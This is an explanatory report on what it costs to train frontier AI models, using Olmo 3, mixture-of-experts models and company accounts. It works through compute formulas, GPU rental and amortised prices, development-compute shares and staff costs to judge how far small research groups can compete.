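# What It Costs to Train a Frontier AI Model, and How Far Small Research Groups Can Compete

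## What training a frontier model involves

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, each a likely continuation of the text before it. Developers train the model rather than writing rules for how it chooses each piece. Training starts with a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers combined by simple arithmetic. Developers then use an enormous number of examples to adjust these numbers until the output is good. The numbers are called parameters, or weights, and current models have from a few billion to a trillion or more.

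Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given date. Only a handful of companies make them, and the usual explanation is the compute required, meaning the arithmetic that training takes and the chips that perform it. This arithmetic is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step such as an addition or multiplication. A model's training compute is the total used to train it, which can reach figures such as 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros). Laws with compute thresholds use the same unit.

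Olmo 3 is a convenient model to follow from start to finish because its developer, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, publishes nearly everything about how it trains, while large labs publish little. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of the process. The larger version of the model has 32 billion parameters.

### From raw text to a base model

The work begins with collecting text. The Olmo team gathered crawled web pages, academic PDFs and other sources, and removed duplicates. This left about 9 trillion tokens, from which the team drew a training mix of about 6 trillion. A token is the piece of text a model reads or writes in one step, such as a short word, part of a longer word, or a punctuation mark.

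Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, consists of repeatedly predicting the next token. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) gives the example of a model that is given "I really like" and assigns a probability to the word that actually follows, "chocolate". The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 10% gives 2.3. The pretraining loss, which some authors call log-perplexity, is the average over every token in the text, and lower is better. Developers compute it on text that they kept out of training to measure how good a model has become.

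The chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), repeat one cycle throughout pretraining. They run a batch of text forward through the network to get predictions, work backward to find which way each parameter should move to lower the loss, and shift each one slightly in that direction. A model of Olmo's size and the working data needed to train it do not fit in one chip's memory, so hundreds of chips split the job and exchange results at every step.

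Developers count chip time in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour. Olmo 3's main pretraining phase covered 5.5 trillion tokens and took about 9.5 days on 512 Nvidia H100 GPUs, then 35 days on 1,024 of them, for a total of a little under a million GPU-hours. Chips do less arithmetic in an hour than their peak speed would allow, because they wait for data from memory and from one another. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. For example, a chip that could perform 1,000 trillion operations a second but averages 350 trillion has a utilisation of 35%. Failures also use up GPU-hours, and the Olmo figures include time lost to crashes and restarts.

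The Olmo team finished with two shorter phases. The first, midtraining, used 100 billion tokens of selected material, with a large share of mathematics, code and question answering. The second used another 100 billion tokens, including many long documents, so that the model could handle inputs of up to about 65,000 tokens. This order has become standard. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the same sequence for a fully open model built on AMD hardware. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a much larger midtraining phase of about 600 billion tokens, with the maximum text length rising in steps from 16,000 to 256,000 tokens.

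The model at this point is called a base model. It contains a great deal of knowledge and can continue any text plausibly, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

### Post-training

Post-training supplies those habits and much of the model's skill at reasoning and coding. For Olmo 3 it had three steps. Supervised fine-tuning works like pretraining on a smaller scale, except that the model trains on example answers, many of them with the reasoning written out. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers, one better than the other, and makes answers like the better one more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, and a program checks each one, for example by comparing a number with the correct answer or running tests on code. Training then makes attempts like the successful ones more probable.

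In this last step, the chips spend much of their time generating attempts. They are harder to keep busy than in pretraining, where they process long stretches of text at once, because a model generates text one token at a time. Olmo's post-training took about 9 days, compared with about 47 for pretraining, midtraining and the long-document phase combined. Those 9 days include running each step several times with different settings.

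Recipes for post-training change quickly. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the shift toward large-scale reinforcement learning to 2025 and DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model whose reported low cost drew wide attention that January. According to the survey, developers began in 2026 to train several specialist models and merge them into one. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes this approach, with one specialist for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety, all trained from the same base model.

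OpenAI released unusually direct evidence of how much each training stage contributes to a finished model's ability when Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. If so, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that since February 2026 the loss has been falling about seven times faster than before. However, OpenAI measured the loss on a small held-out sample of its own code, and Mowshowitz reports one researcher's worry that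 the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. If the measurements are sound, a group able to do only post-training had access to most of the recent gains until about a year ago, and has access to a smaller part of them now.

Such a group needs someone else's base model, so it depends on what developers release. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and train them further. Fully open models such as Olmo 3 also come with their data, code and intermediate versions. The leading American labs sell access to their best models but do not release the weights. They also reuse base models across releases. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines* (Shankar, 2026) infers from models' answers about dated news events that, as of August, all of Anthropic's models from Opus 4.7 onward came from a single pretraining run. This is an outside estimate,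 but it is a reason not to assume that every new release required a new base model.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Olmo 3 uses every parameter to process every token. Most of the largest current models instead use a mixture-of-experts design, which changes how their training cost is calculated. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) explains that this design replaces some of the network's large blocks with smaller sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. A mixture-of-experts model therefore has both a total parameter count and a smaller count of active parameters, those used for a given token.

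*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the example of Mixtral 8x7B, a model with eight experts per layer, two of which process each token. Only 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters are active for a given token, so processing a token takes about as much arithmetic as in an ordinary 13-billion-parameter model. The model still needs enough memory for all 47 billion, because the router can select any expert for any token.

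Newer models use a much smaller share of their experts for each token. Microsoft AI's model routes each token to 8 of 512 experts. The model described in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), from the Chinese start-up MiniMax, uses 8 of 256.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Main pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 32 billion | 100% | 5.5 trillion |
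| MiniMax-M2 | 229.9 billion | 9.8 billion | 4% | 29.2 trillion |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 962 billion | 34.7 billion | 4% | 30 trillion |

Microsoft's model has thirty times as many total parameters as Olmo 3, but the two need roughly the same arithmetic per token. Their pretraining compute differs mainly because they were trained on different numbers of tokens. Estimating the compute for Microsoft's model from the headline figure of "one trillion parameters" would overstate it by a factor of nearly thirty.

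The saving in FLOP does not always carry over to GPU-hours, because routing sends data back and forth between chips and can overload some experts while others sit idle. Microsoft AI compared its layout, which alternates expert layers with ordinary ones, against two layouts with experts in every layer. Each of those two came within about 6% of the alternating layout when measured in FLOP, but the alternating layout reached the same quality in 73% of the hours that one took and 82% of the hours that the other took.

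### What more compute buys

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to training runs of different sizes, that relate loss to compute. Microsoft AI uses a common form, L = A·C^(−α) + E, in which L is the loss, C is the compute, E is a floor that loss cannot go below however much compute is used, and A and α are constants estimated from the runs. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining distance to the floor, so returns diminish. If α were 0.1, the first tenfold increase would remove about 21% of the original distance and the second only another 16%. The constants depend on the training method, and a better method reaches the same loss with less compute, which is a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Because loss falls predictably as compute grows, a developer can test ideas on small models and use the results to forecast the large model's loss. Microsoft AI's test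 series started at 365 million active parameters, about a hundredth of the final size.

Loss is only a stand-in for what people want from a model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, and notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Two models with equal loss can therefore differ considerably once finished. Mowshowitz observes that losses from different labs are also hard to compare, because each lab uses its own data and its own way of splitting text into tokens. Some researchers skip loss and predict test scores directly. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple power law linked training budget to accuracy on several popular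 tests, provided that the ratio of tokens to parameters stayed fixed. This condition matters because forecasts of scores on particular tests often fail when the set-up changes.

### What counts as the frontier

A model is frontier-level if it performs on broad tests about as well as the best publicly released models of the same date. A fixed score would go out of date as models improve. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the best model scored 43.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, when the test appeared in 2020. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. The practical ceiling is about 93% because some 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

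The research group Epoch AI avoids this problem by combining many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 in November 2025. A new model with that score in December 2026 would match the frontier of late 2025 but be well behind newer releases.

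A claim that a small developer has "caught up" can mean several things, the most demanding being that it has matched today's best model overall. That takes strength in coding, science, long tasks and many languages at once, and the best models keep improving during the months that training takes. Microsoft AI had about 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for pretraining, but the parity it reported in June 2026 was with models of similar size and with Sonnet 4.6, which was not Anthropic's largest model.

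Matching the best model in one domain is a narrower aim. ZGCM-1, for example, concentrates on mathematics and on searches in which the model plans its own queries. Mathematics and code suit this approach because a program can check the answers, which makes a reliable signal for reinforcement learning easy to produce. Success in these domains is weak evidence of ability in others. The updated Olmo 3.1 Think scored 78.1 on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, against 70.9 for the open-weight Qwen 3 32B, but it trailed 57.5 to 67.3 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

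A third aim is to match the best model of a year ago. That target is fixed, while published methods and open-weight models keep improving. Ivanov estimates how much this helps in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models have the same loss, scores on Epoch's index have risen about 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (95% interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the result extends to the large labs' closed models. If it does, a group that can never afford a stronger base model will still keep surpassing the scores of earlier leading models, but it will fall further behind the current leaders.

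### Who is competing

Organisations that train AI models differ in scale by several orders of magnitude. A university group typically has tens or hundreds of GPUs of its own. A non-profit or young start-up may have from several hundred to a few thousand; the Allen Institute, for example, used 1,024 H100s for Olmo 3. In this report, "small group" means any organisation with up to a few thousand GPUs.

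A large lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, spends billions of dollars a year on compute. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining a leading model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. The upper end of that range is at least a hundred times as many chips as the Olmo team had.

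Some start-ups fall between small research groups and the frontier labs. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies, train large models from scratch, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two combined.

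## Estimating the cost of the final training run

Two short calculations give the cost of the final training run, the one that produces the released model. The first estimates how much arithmetic the run takes, and the second converts that arithmetic into GPU-hours and then dollars. Neither includes the cost of experiments or salaries.

### From parameters to dollars

For a language model, a good approximation is:

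Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each training token. When a token passes forward through the network, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP, because it works out how the loss depends on both the parameters and the values passing between layers. The formula leaves out the arithmetic that compares tokens with one another, which is a small part of the total unless the texts are very long. If a model trains on the same text twice, that text's tokens count twice.

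Olmo 3's main pretraining phase, with 32 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion tokens, comes to 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, with 34.7 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens, comes to about 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Using total instead of active parameters for MAI-Thinking-1 would give 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the 10^26 threshold in some laws.

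To turn FLOP into money, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this equation:

Cost = training compute ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Peak speed is in FLOP per second and an hour has 3,600 seconds, so the terms before the price give the number of GPU-hours.

If the training compute and the GPU-hours are both known, we can solve the equation for utilisation. Olmo 3's main phase took about 977,000 H100-hours. At the chip's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, the GPUs could have performed 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, and the model needed 1.1 × 10^24. Utilisation was therefore about 30%, counting the time lost to crashes.

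### A run on 4,000 GPUs

A group at the upper end of what counts as small might use 4,000 H100s for 100 days at 35% utilisation, paying $2 per GPU-hour.

- 4,000 chips × 100 days × 24 hours = 9.6 million GPU-hours
- 9.6 million GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion FLOP per second × 0.35 ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP
- 9.6 million GPU-hours × $2 ≈ $19 million

This is nearly twice the pretraining compute of MAI-Thinking-1 and eleven times that of Olmo 3's main phase. Cost is proportional to compute, so on the same assumptions a 10^25 FLOP run takes 8 million GPU-hours and costs about $16 million, and a 10^26 FLOP run costs about $160 million.

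A hundred days is a realistic length for a serious run. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the training time of leading models at over 100 days. Longer runs are possible, but chips and methods improve while a run is under way, so beyond a certain length a developer would do better to start later with the improved ones. Epoch AI estimates that length at about nine months, with a range of six to fourteen. In nine months, 4,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Reaching 10^26 would take them more than two years, so a group with that many chips would need more or faster ones, even if it could pay for the longer run.

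### What the same run costs at current prices

Two dollars an hour was too low a price for renting an H100 by late 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The index covers smaller specialist cloud companies and gives more weight to large rentals, so it is the better guide for someone renting thousands of chips. Large clouds can charge far more. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists prepaid blocks from Amazon's cloud at $5.97 per H100-hour.

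Newer chips cost more per hour but do more computation in that time. Nvidia's B200 has a peak 16-bit speed of about 2,250 trillion FLOP per second, 2.3 times that of the H100. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı) gives a median on-demand price of $5.45 an hour in November 2026 for a group of recent chips. The group includes a consumer card and an AMD chip as well as the B200, so this is only a rough price for the B200.

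| Chip and price | Price per GPU-hour | 10^25 FLOP | 4,000-GPU example (1.2 × 10^25) | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, round figure | $2.00 | $16 million | $19 million | $160 million |
| H100, completed rentals | $2.74 | $22 million | $26 million | $220 million |
| H100, median advertised | $3.53 | $28 million | $34 million | $283 million |
| H100, Amazon prepaid | $5.97 | $48 million | $57 million | $479 million |
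| B200, median for recent chips | $5.45 | $19 million | $23 million | $192 million |

All the rows are based on an assumed utilisation of 35%. At that utilisation, the B200 is the cheapest source of computing at late-2026 prices, and about 1,760 B200s could do as much in 100 days as 4,000 H100s. The saving shrinks if the group's software cannot keep the B200s as busy as the H100s. With H100s at $2.74 an hour, it would disappear if B200 utilisation fell to about 31%.

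A group that plans a run months ahead also has to allow for large changes in price. Tunguz, an investor, reported in April 2026 that the rental price of a B200 had risen from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks on one index. The example run would have cost about $10 million at the first price and $21 million at the second. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that H100 rents also rose, by 40%, and attributes the shortage to demand for Anthropic's models and for open models, and to newly funded AI companies looking for chips. Computer hardware does not usually become more expensive to rent as it ages, but a budget that assumed falling prices would have been too low in 2026.

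### How the speed figures mislead

A chip has a higher peak speed when it works on numbers stored with fewer bits, and many developers now do part of the training arithmetic in 8 bits instead of 16. Denain and Wu use 989 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit training on the H800, a version of the H100 made for China, and 1,513 trillion for the one model in their sample whose developer reported 8-bit training. Nvidia's specifications for the standard H100 give about 1,979 trillion for 8-bit work. They also list 1,979 trillion as a 16-bit speed, but only for a special mode that skips half the numbers, which ordinary training does not use. Putting that figure into the formula while keeping utilisation at 35% would halve the estimated cost of the run.

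The peak speed and the utilisation have to refer to the same precision. A run that reaches 35% of the 16-bit peak reaches only about 18% of the 8-bit peak, because the 8-bit peak is about twice as high.

Utilisation varies more than the speed figures do. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, so the worked example's 35% is the top of their range. They chose a low range because the H800 has slower memory and slower links between chips than the H100. Olmo 3's 30% suggests a competent small team can come close to 35% on H100s. At 15%, however, 10^25 FLOP would cost $37 million instead of $16 million.

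Reinforcement learning keeps the chips less busy and is harder to price. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilisation in their main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix, which suggests that people outside the labs don't know this number well. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^25 FLOP costs $56 million at 10% utilisation and $112 million at 5%.

A modest amount of reinforcement learning can therefore take up a large part of the budget. Suppose a run uses 10^25 FLOP, nine-tenths of it in pretraining at 35% utilisation and one-tenth in reinforcement learning at 10%. The pretraining costs $14.4 million and the reinforcement learning $5.6 million, so reinforcement learning accounts for 28% of the cost with a tenth of the FLOP. The factor of 6 applies to tokens that the model trains on, while a token that the model only generates takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, because there is no backward pass.

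### Renting and owning

So far the price has been a rental price, which suits a group that rents. Large labs often own their chips or have private deals, and what a run costs them is mostly the value that the chips lose while it lasts. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, call this the amortised cost. They assume that hardware loses value at the rate at which newer chips improve, which they put at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. After one year a chip is worth about 72% of its original price. Their formula is:

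Amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × GPU-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

A year has 8,760 hours, and a loss of 0.14 orders of magnitude per year corresponds to a yearly rate of 0.32. The estimate then adds the cost of electricity.

If each H100 in the earlier 4,000-GPU example costs $40,000 new, including its share of the servers and network, the cluster costs $160 million. Over 100 days it loses about $14 million in value and uses perhaps $1 million of electricity, for a total of about $15 million. Renting the GPUs for the same run costs $19 million at $2 per GPU-hour and $26 million at $2.74. But if the group has no other use for the chips it bought and cannot resell them, its real cost is much closer to the full $160 million.

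The same distinction produces very different figures for GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues estimate that its final run had an amortised cost of $40 million, which is what the run cost a company that went on using the chips. They estimate that the hardware OpenAI used cost $800 million to buy, which is what a newcomer would have had to spend to build the same cluster.

In Cottier and colleagues' study, rental estimates were on average about twice the amortised ones. Both methods can be checked against spending data that developers published for two models. Meta's training log for OPT-175B, a 2022 model, implies a cost of $1.98 million, compared with estimates of $1.5 million by rental and $0.7 million by amortisation. For BLOOM, a model from a public research collaboration, the final run's share of the grant was about $1.2 million, compared with estimates of $2 million by rental and $0.8 million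 by amortisation. Two small models are not enough to establish which method is more accurate, and the researchers consider their amortised estimates for models trained on GPUs accurate only to within a factor of three or four.

The factor of two also depends on prices at the time. Cottier and colleagues mostly used large clouds' listed prices for three-year commitments. When Epoch AI later estimated the cost of xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, it assumed a rent of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour. Both methods gave $490 million because rents had fallen close to the cost of ownership. Rents have risen since, so the gap has probably reopened, although chips that rent for more are also losing value more slowly than the amortisation formula assumes.

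Whoever quotes a training cost should therefore state which of these it is. DeepSeek's famous figure, for example, is a rental one.

### How costs grew up to 2023

The best-known study of the trend is the same work by Cottier and colleagues, most of whom were at Epoch AI. They took a database of notable AI models and kept those that were among the ten largest by training compute at release. For each model, they found or estimated the type of chip and the number of chip-hours, looked up what the chips cost at the time, added the cost of servers and networking, and applied the amortisation formula. Google does not sell the chips it designs for itself, so for Google's models they estimated what the chips cost to make and what similar chips sold for. On average, the AI chips made up 44% of the cost, other server parts 29%, networking between servers 17% and energy 9%.

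*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) summarises the first version of the study, which covered 45 models and found that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95% interval 2.0 to 3.1). The revised paper covers 41 models and finds the same rate (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9). Using rental prices gives nearly the same growth, 2.5-fold a year. The growth rates are more reliable than the individual cost estimates, because an error that changes every model's cost by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate.

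The growth rate of training costs depends on which models and years are included. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) reports a rate for the largest models that works out to 2.8-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth at 3.5-fold a year, and its other figures imply a similar rate. Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, and AI chips have delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023, so spending would have to rise about 3.4-fold a year to sustain that growth in compute.

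Extending the 2.4-fold trend from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, Cottier and colleagues forecast a billion-dollar training run by the start of 2027.

### The most expensive runs of 2025 and 2026

No public estimate of a training run's cost has yet reached $1 billion. Grok 4, the largest run Epoch AI knows of at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, cost an estimated $490 million in 2025, compared with the roughly $300 million implied by a trend of 2.4-fold growth a year. The record has hardly risen since. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch's database up to July 2026 and finds that, after adjusting for inflation, the cost has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to about $400 million in 2023 dollars. That is a doubling each year. The 2.4-fold trend would have given about $740 million by July 2026, and a 3.5-fold trend about $2.6 billion.

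One explanation is that the labs have spent their growing budgets on things other than bigger final runs. Another is that they have done larger runs whose cost outsiders can't estimate. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models. For such models, Epoch AI has to estimate compute from public information about the hardware or from benchmark scores. Estimates from benchmark scores are risky when training methods are improving quickly, because a more efficient developer can get the same score with less compute.

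Even the estimate for Grok 4, the best-documented large run of 2025, is uncertain. Epoch AI bases it on 246 million H100-hours, which it derived from xAI's disclosures about the previous model and assumptions about how much xAI scaled up. Performing 5 × 10^26 FLOP in that time requires a utilisation of 57% of the 16-bit peak. This is far above the usual range, and reinforcement learning would normally lower it. If xAI did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits, 57% is believable. Otherwise the FLOP figure is probably too high, or the GPU-hours too low. Pricing 5 × 10^26 FLOP at 35% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour gives $800 million, so the cost is uncertain by a factor of nearly two even if the FLOP figure is right.

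According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Outsiders had generally guessed higher. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a clarification that the limit includes post-training, and a reply to that post points out that the largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. The figure may also not apply to other labs. IT之家 reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their data.

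At $2.74 per GPU-hour and 35% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $220 million. If half of the compute went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the cost would be nearly $500 million. Either sum is small next to Anthropic's total spending on computing, which Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts at an annual rate of almost $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023.

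## Adding the costs that the final run leaves out

A company's compute bill exceeds the cost of a single training run partly because it also covers serving customers. Much of the rest of the difference is spent on model work outside the final run. Development compute includes both this work and the final runs, and companies usually list it in their accounts as research and development (R&D) compute. A project also has to pay for data and staff, and often for chips it reserved before it had a use for them.

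### Experiments, failed runs and data

Experiments on small models cost little. For the $19 million run on 4,000 GPUs, a test with a thousandth of the compute costs about $19,000, one with a hundredth $190,000, and one with a tenth $1.9 million. A team that runs 100 tests of the smallest size, 20 of the middle size and 3 of the largest would spend $11.4 million, half of it on the 3 largest. Skipping those would be risky, because some changes that help a small model don't help a larger one.

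So a small group can afford to look for improvements, at least among ideas that already work in small models, but confirming them near full size is expensive. It is harder to say how many ideas a group would have to try for each success. Companies that disclose their development compute report only a total, which doesn't show what any particular discovery cost.

Some full-size runs fail, and some produce models that the developer never releases. If the team in the example abandons its run halfway and starts again, it loses $9.5 million. A large lab can afford that loss, but a group whose budget covers only one model should hold some money back for a restart.

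Many developers also train on synthetic data, which is text generated by another model. Generating a trillion tokens with a model that has 35 billion active parameters takes about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, which costs roughly $400,000 at 10% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour. If the team keeps only a tenth of the generated text, ending up with a trillion tokens costs about $4 million.

Developers have to buy other data and some of the environments for reinforcement learning. An environment consists of a set of tasks, the software in which the model attempts them, and a program that scores the result. Cottier and colleagues leave the cost of acquiring data out of their estimates, and Denain and Wu count only compute, so a budget based on either study needs a separate line for data and environments.

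### The final run's share at three companies

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on development compute in 2024 and that only about a tenth of it went to the final runs of released models. In January 2026, two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to publish their accounts. Denain and Wu used those accounts to add two more cases.

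| Company and period | Development compute | Share spent on final runs | Final runs in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai, year to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

For the two Chinese companies, the total comes from the listing documents and the cost of the final runs is an estimate. Denain and Wu took the training compute of each released model, mostly from Epoch AI's database, and converted it to dollars with the equation in the previous section. They matched each year of spending with the models released in the 12-month period starting one quarter later, because developers spend the money some months before a release. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation and the price of a GPU-hour, which they assumed was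 between $1.50 and $3.00.

The results are uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction, and MiniMax's by more. Much of MiniMax's share comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run cost between $5 million and $51 million (90% interval), with a median of $18 million. If MiniMax's other models are held at their central estimates, the company's share ranges from about 16% to 48% across that interval. Excluding the Hailuo models gives a share of 12.2% (90% interval 6.4% to 23.5%). This is a low estimate because Denain and Wu removed the final runs of the Hailuo models but could not remove the experiments behind them. Z.ai's share depends on the same guesses about prices and utilisation, so its interval is probably about as wide.

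The totals may also be wrong. Epoch AI's breakdown of the companies' spending lists $142 million of development compute for MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025, almost exactly what Denain and Wu give for twelve months. If the nine-month figure is right, MiniMax spent more than that over the full year, and final runs made up less than 22.6% of the total. For Z.ai, the breakdown lists $183 million in the first half of 2025, which would leave only $33 million of its total for the previous six months. Z.ai's total also covers only the fees it paid to outside computing services. Including the hardware it owns would push final runs' share below 12.3%.

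Still, the main finding is hard to overturn, because even at 48%, MiniMax would have used less than half of its development compute on final runs.

The final run probably accounts for a larger share of a developer's FLOP than of its spending. Chips sit idle more during research, while teams debug or wait between runs, so a dollar spent on experiments usually buys less computation than a dollar spent on final training. Multiplying a model's training compute by ten would therefore probably overestimate the developer's total FLOP.

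### What the shares imply for a $19 million run

Dividing $19 million by the three shares gives a development compute cost of about $85 million to $200 million. Cottier and colleagues had assumed much less, putting total development compute at 1.2 to 4 times the final run, based on what was known about GPT-3, OPT-175B, BLOOM and Meta's computing infrastructure.

| Basis | Final run's share | Development compute, including the $19 million run |
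|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues, low end | 83% | $23 million |
| Cottier and colleagues, high end | 25% | $76 million |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | $84 million |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | $154 million |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | $198 million |

The estimates differ partly because Cottier and colleagues were estimating the cost of developing one model, while a company's accounts also include video models, abandoned ideas and research for models that it will release years later. In the earlier example, adding the $11.4 million of experiments would bring the total to about $30 million, or 1.6 times the cost of the final run, before any failures or synthetic data. A group that wants to train one model by a known method should start from the lower part of the table. A start-up that intends to keep releasing models will end up in the upper part of the range.

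Renting the same 4,000 GPUs for a year at $2 per GPU-hour costs $70 million and leaves 265 days for other work after the 100-day final run. At that rate, $85 million pays for about 15 months and $200 million for nearly three years. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, the range of $85 million to $200 million becomes roughly $115 million to $275 million.

### Why a follower may need less

A company at the frontier has to test many ideas that turn out not to work at scale. Denain and Wu expect a company further back to skip much of this testing. It can learn from papers and rumours, study how a leading model behaves, or train on that model's outputs (distillation). Even knowing that a result is possible helps, because the team can concentrate on reaching it. The saving, sometimes called a follower's discount, is probably largest for a group that reuses a fully open recipe such as Olmo 3's.

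If followers save on experiments, final runs should take a larger share of their development compute. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Denain and Wu note that, according to Anthropic, it extracted over 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Z.ai is also a follower, but its final-run share is close to OpenAI's.

Estimates this uncertain, for only three companies, can't settle the question. Most of MiniMax's lead over the other two disappears without its video models, and OpenAI's share comes from an earlier estimate for a different period. The share is also an indirect test, since a follower can copy methods that make the final run cheaper too. If the experiments and the final run both cost half as much, the share stays the same.

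The dollar totals are more suggestive. MiniMax spent about 1/35 as much as OpenAI on development compute, and Z.ai about 1/23. But neither was at the frontier, so we can't tell from these totals what matching OpenAI's models would have cost them. The discount is a good reason for a small group to copy proven methods where it can, but not to subtract a fixed percentage from its budget.

### Staff

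The most detailed public estimates of staff costs are for four older models: GPT-3, OPT-175B (Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3), GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. For most of them, Cottier and colleagues counted the contributors named on the model's paper and assumed that a typical contributor spent 20% of their time on the model. They multiplied the number of contributors by that share, the length of the project and typical pay, which had a median of $330,000 a year including equity, taxes and benefits.

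Staff made up 29–49% of the total development cost, computing hardware 47–64%, and energy 2–6%. Without equity, the staff share falls to about a fifth to a third. The 49% is for Gemini Ultra and is probably too high for a typical frontier model. Its paper lists 941 contributors, many of whom may have done very little, and Google's own chips cost it less than other companies pay for theirs. The staff share changed little from GPT-3 to GPT-4, because the number of contributors grew from 25 to 284 while the hardware cost of the whole development rose from $4 million to $90 million.

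The staff share of 29–49% is based on amortised hardware costs and would be lower for a group that rents. Rental estimates are on average twice the amortised ones, and doubling the compute cost reduces the staff share to 17–32%. That is closer to the recent accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai in Epoch AI's breakdown.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
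| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Development compute | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
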